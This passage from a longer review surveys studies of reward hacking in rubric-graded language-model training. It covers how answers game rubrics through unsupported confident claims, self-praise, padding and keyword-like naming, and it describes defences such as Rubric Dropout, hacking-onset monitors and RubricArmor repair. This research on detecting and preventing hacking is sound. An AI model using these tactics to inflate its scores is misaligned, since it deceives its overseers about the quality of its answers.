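Language models often write these rubrics, since experts are expensive. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested eleven models as rubric writers on questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence. One question asked for the probability, as a single percentage, that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric from one version of Claude Sonnet gave 20 points for answering "0.0%", as though a lack of trials meant the probability was zero. A dishonest answer that followed this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one that explained the problem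 scored 36.

Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score well on each rubric, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it, and Opus 5 checked it against a list of claims the evidence permits. The dishonest answer matched or beat the honest one on 8 per cent of 150 questions with the best model's rubrics and 26 per cent with the worst model's. On 45 harder questions the range was 36 to 98 per cent, whereas rubrics built from the list of permitted claims were never beaten. Three of the models were told to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence, but their rubrics still failed on 22 to 49 per cent of the harder questions.

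These figures measure what a capable attacker can do when it can see the rubric. A model in training doesn't see the rubric and has to find weaknesses by trial and error, so it might never find some of them.

### Attempts to fix it

Rubric Dropout is the simplest remedy in these studies. At each training step, it hides a random share of the criteria and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is hidden, while a generally good answer is rewarded whichever criteria remain.

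| 8-billion-parameter model, average over steps 400–600 | No criteria hidden | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: stronger grader's score | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine: credited by training grader, rejected by stronger | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Science: stronger grader's score | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science: credited by training grader, rejected by stronger | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

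The science results are fairly convincing because models of all three sizes improved. The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 per cent with half the criteria hidden and 23.2 per cent with none hidden. A second run with half the criteria hidden, which they use elsewhere in the paper, scored 23.1 per cent.

Hiding criteria also works less well when a rubric contains redundant criteria. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and hid each group together, which they report raised the stronger grader's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the same 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the other pair of runs, grouped hiding scored lower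 than ordinary hiding, at 25.1 against 26.2.

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. On science, the run with half the criteria hidden lost 16.4 points after its peak. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a model scoring 67.5 per cent, better than the dropout model at step 600.

The training grader's score keeps rising, so deciding when to stop training requires another signal. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the model without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write answers that satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

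Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that searches the training log for suspicious habits. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when the hacking began. Over six runs with hacking, its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged samples from fixed steps, each missed the hacking in three of the runs. The comparison included no runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

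The remaining approach is to repair the rubric before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does so and adds that Paris is in Asia gets full marks. Their program, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker, itself a language model, writes a bad answer that should satisfy the whole rubric.
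2. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. A repair agent rewrites the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The program keeps the new rubric only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewer approves the change.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row bring no accepted change. The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one go and 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. Training with them gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method applies adversarial training to the rubric instead of the grader. Like ETS's list of flags, a repaired rubric catches only the errors it covers, so a criterion about where Paris is won't catch a false statement about its population.

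### Which behaviours resemble keyword stuffing

The behaviours in these studies fall into four groups, though one answer can show several of them.

| Behaviour | Evidence | Like keyword stuffing? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the subject of a criterion without meeting it | The grader errors in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues | Yes |
| Claiming to have met the requirements | Self-praise, with a planted bonus | No |
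| Padding | Answers nearly three times as long after medical training | Partly |
| Using a gap in the rubric | "0.0%", Paris in Asia, "ligament laxity" | Only if the rubric asks for words |

Naming a requirement without meeting it is the closest match to keyword stuffing. An answer that touches on the right topic, or makes a claim without giving the reason, contains the expected terms without showing the expected knowledge. It usually reads as a normal sentence, so it is harder to spot than Lazare's list.

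Claiming to have met the requirements would earn no points from a keyword program, because teachers don't list phrases like "this answer is thorough" as keywords. The tactic can work only on a grader that interprets the text. Qwen 2.5 nearly always rejected praise without an answer, but praise attached to a real answer is probably harder to discount.

Padding works less directly than it did with e-rater, because a rubric may give no points for length. But each extra sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion, and nearly all the rubric weight is for what an answer includes, so a long answer works like a long list of keywords. When a model was trained on science questions without dropout, its answers near the end of training all ran to the maximum length and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

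Gaps in the rubric are the oldest of the four problems. "Ligament laxity" is literally a keyword rule. The 0.0 per cent for ivermectin is a different problem because the answer states exactly the conclusion the rubric required, but that conclusion is unsupported.

### The stronger grader is also a language model

All of these studies measure hacking by comparing one language model's judgement with another's. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gap between them stays small and the hacking goes undetected. This may have happened in Wang and colleagues' study. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the instruction-trained model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the same model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may also have favoured self-praise.

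Qin and colleagues tested how much the measured success rate of attacks depends on the model that decides whether an answer breaks the rules. They kept 45 rubrics, the attacks on them and the scores unchanged, and replaced only that model. The measured rate was 33.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5, 66.7 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is not known which is most accurate.

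Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that counts passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored within that range, with 80.2 on medicine and 80.1 on science. So when the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credited, it isn't clear which of them an expert would agree with. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, much closer to GPT-OSS-120B than the training runs might suggest.

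The panel members also agreed with each other on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. Agreement is a different measure from macro-F1, but the high rate suggests that the three models may share judgements that experts don't. The experts marked answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these graders. A better check would be to show doctors answers from before and after training, in random order, and ask which they would rather a patient read.
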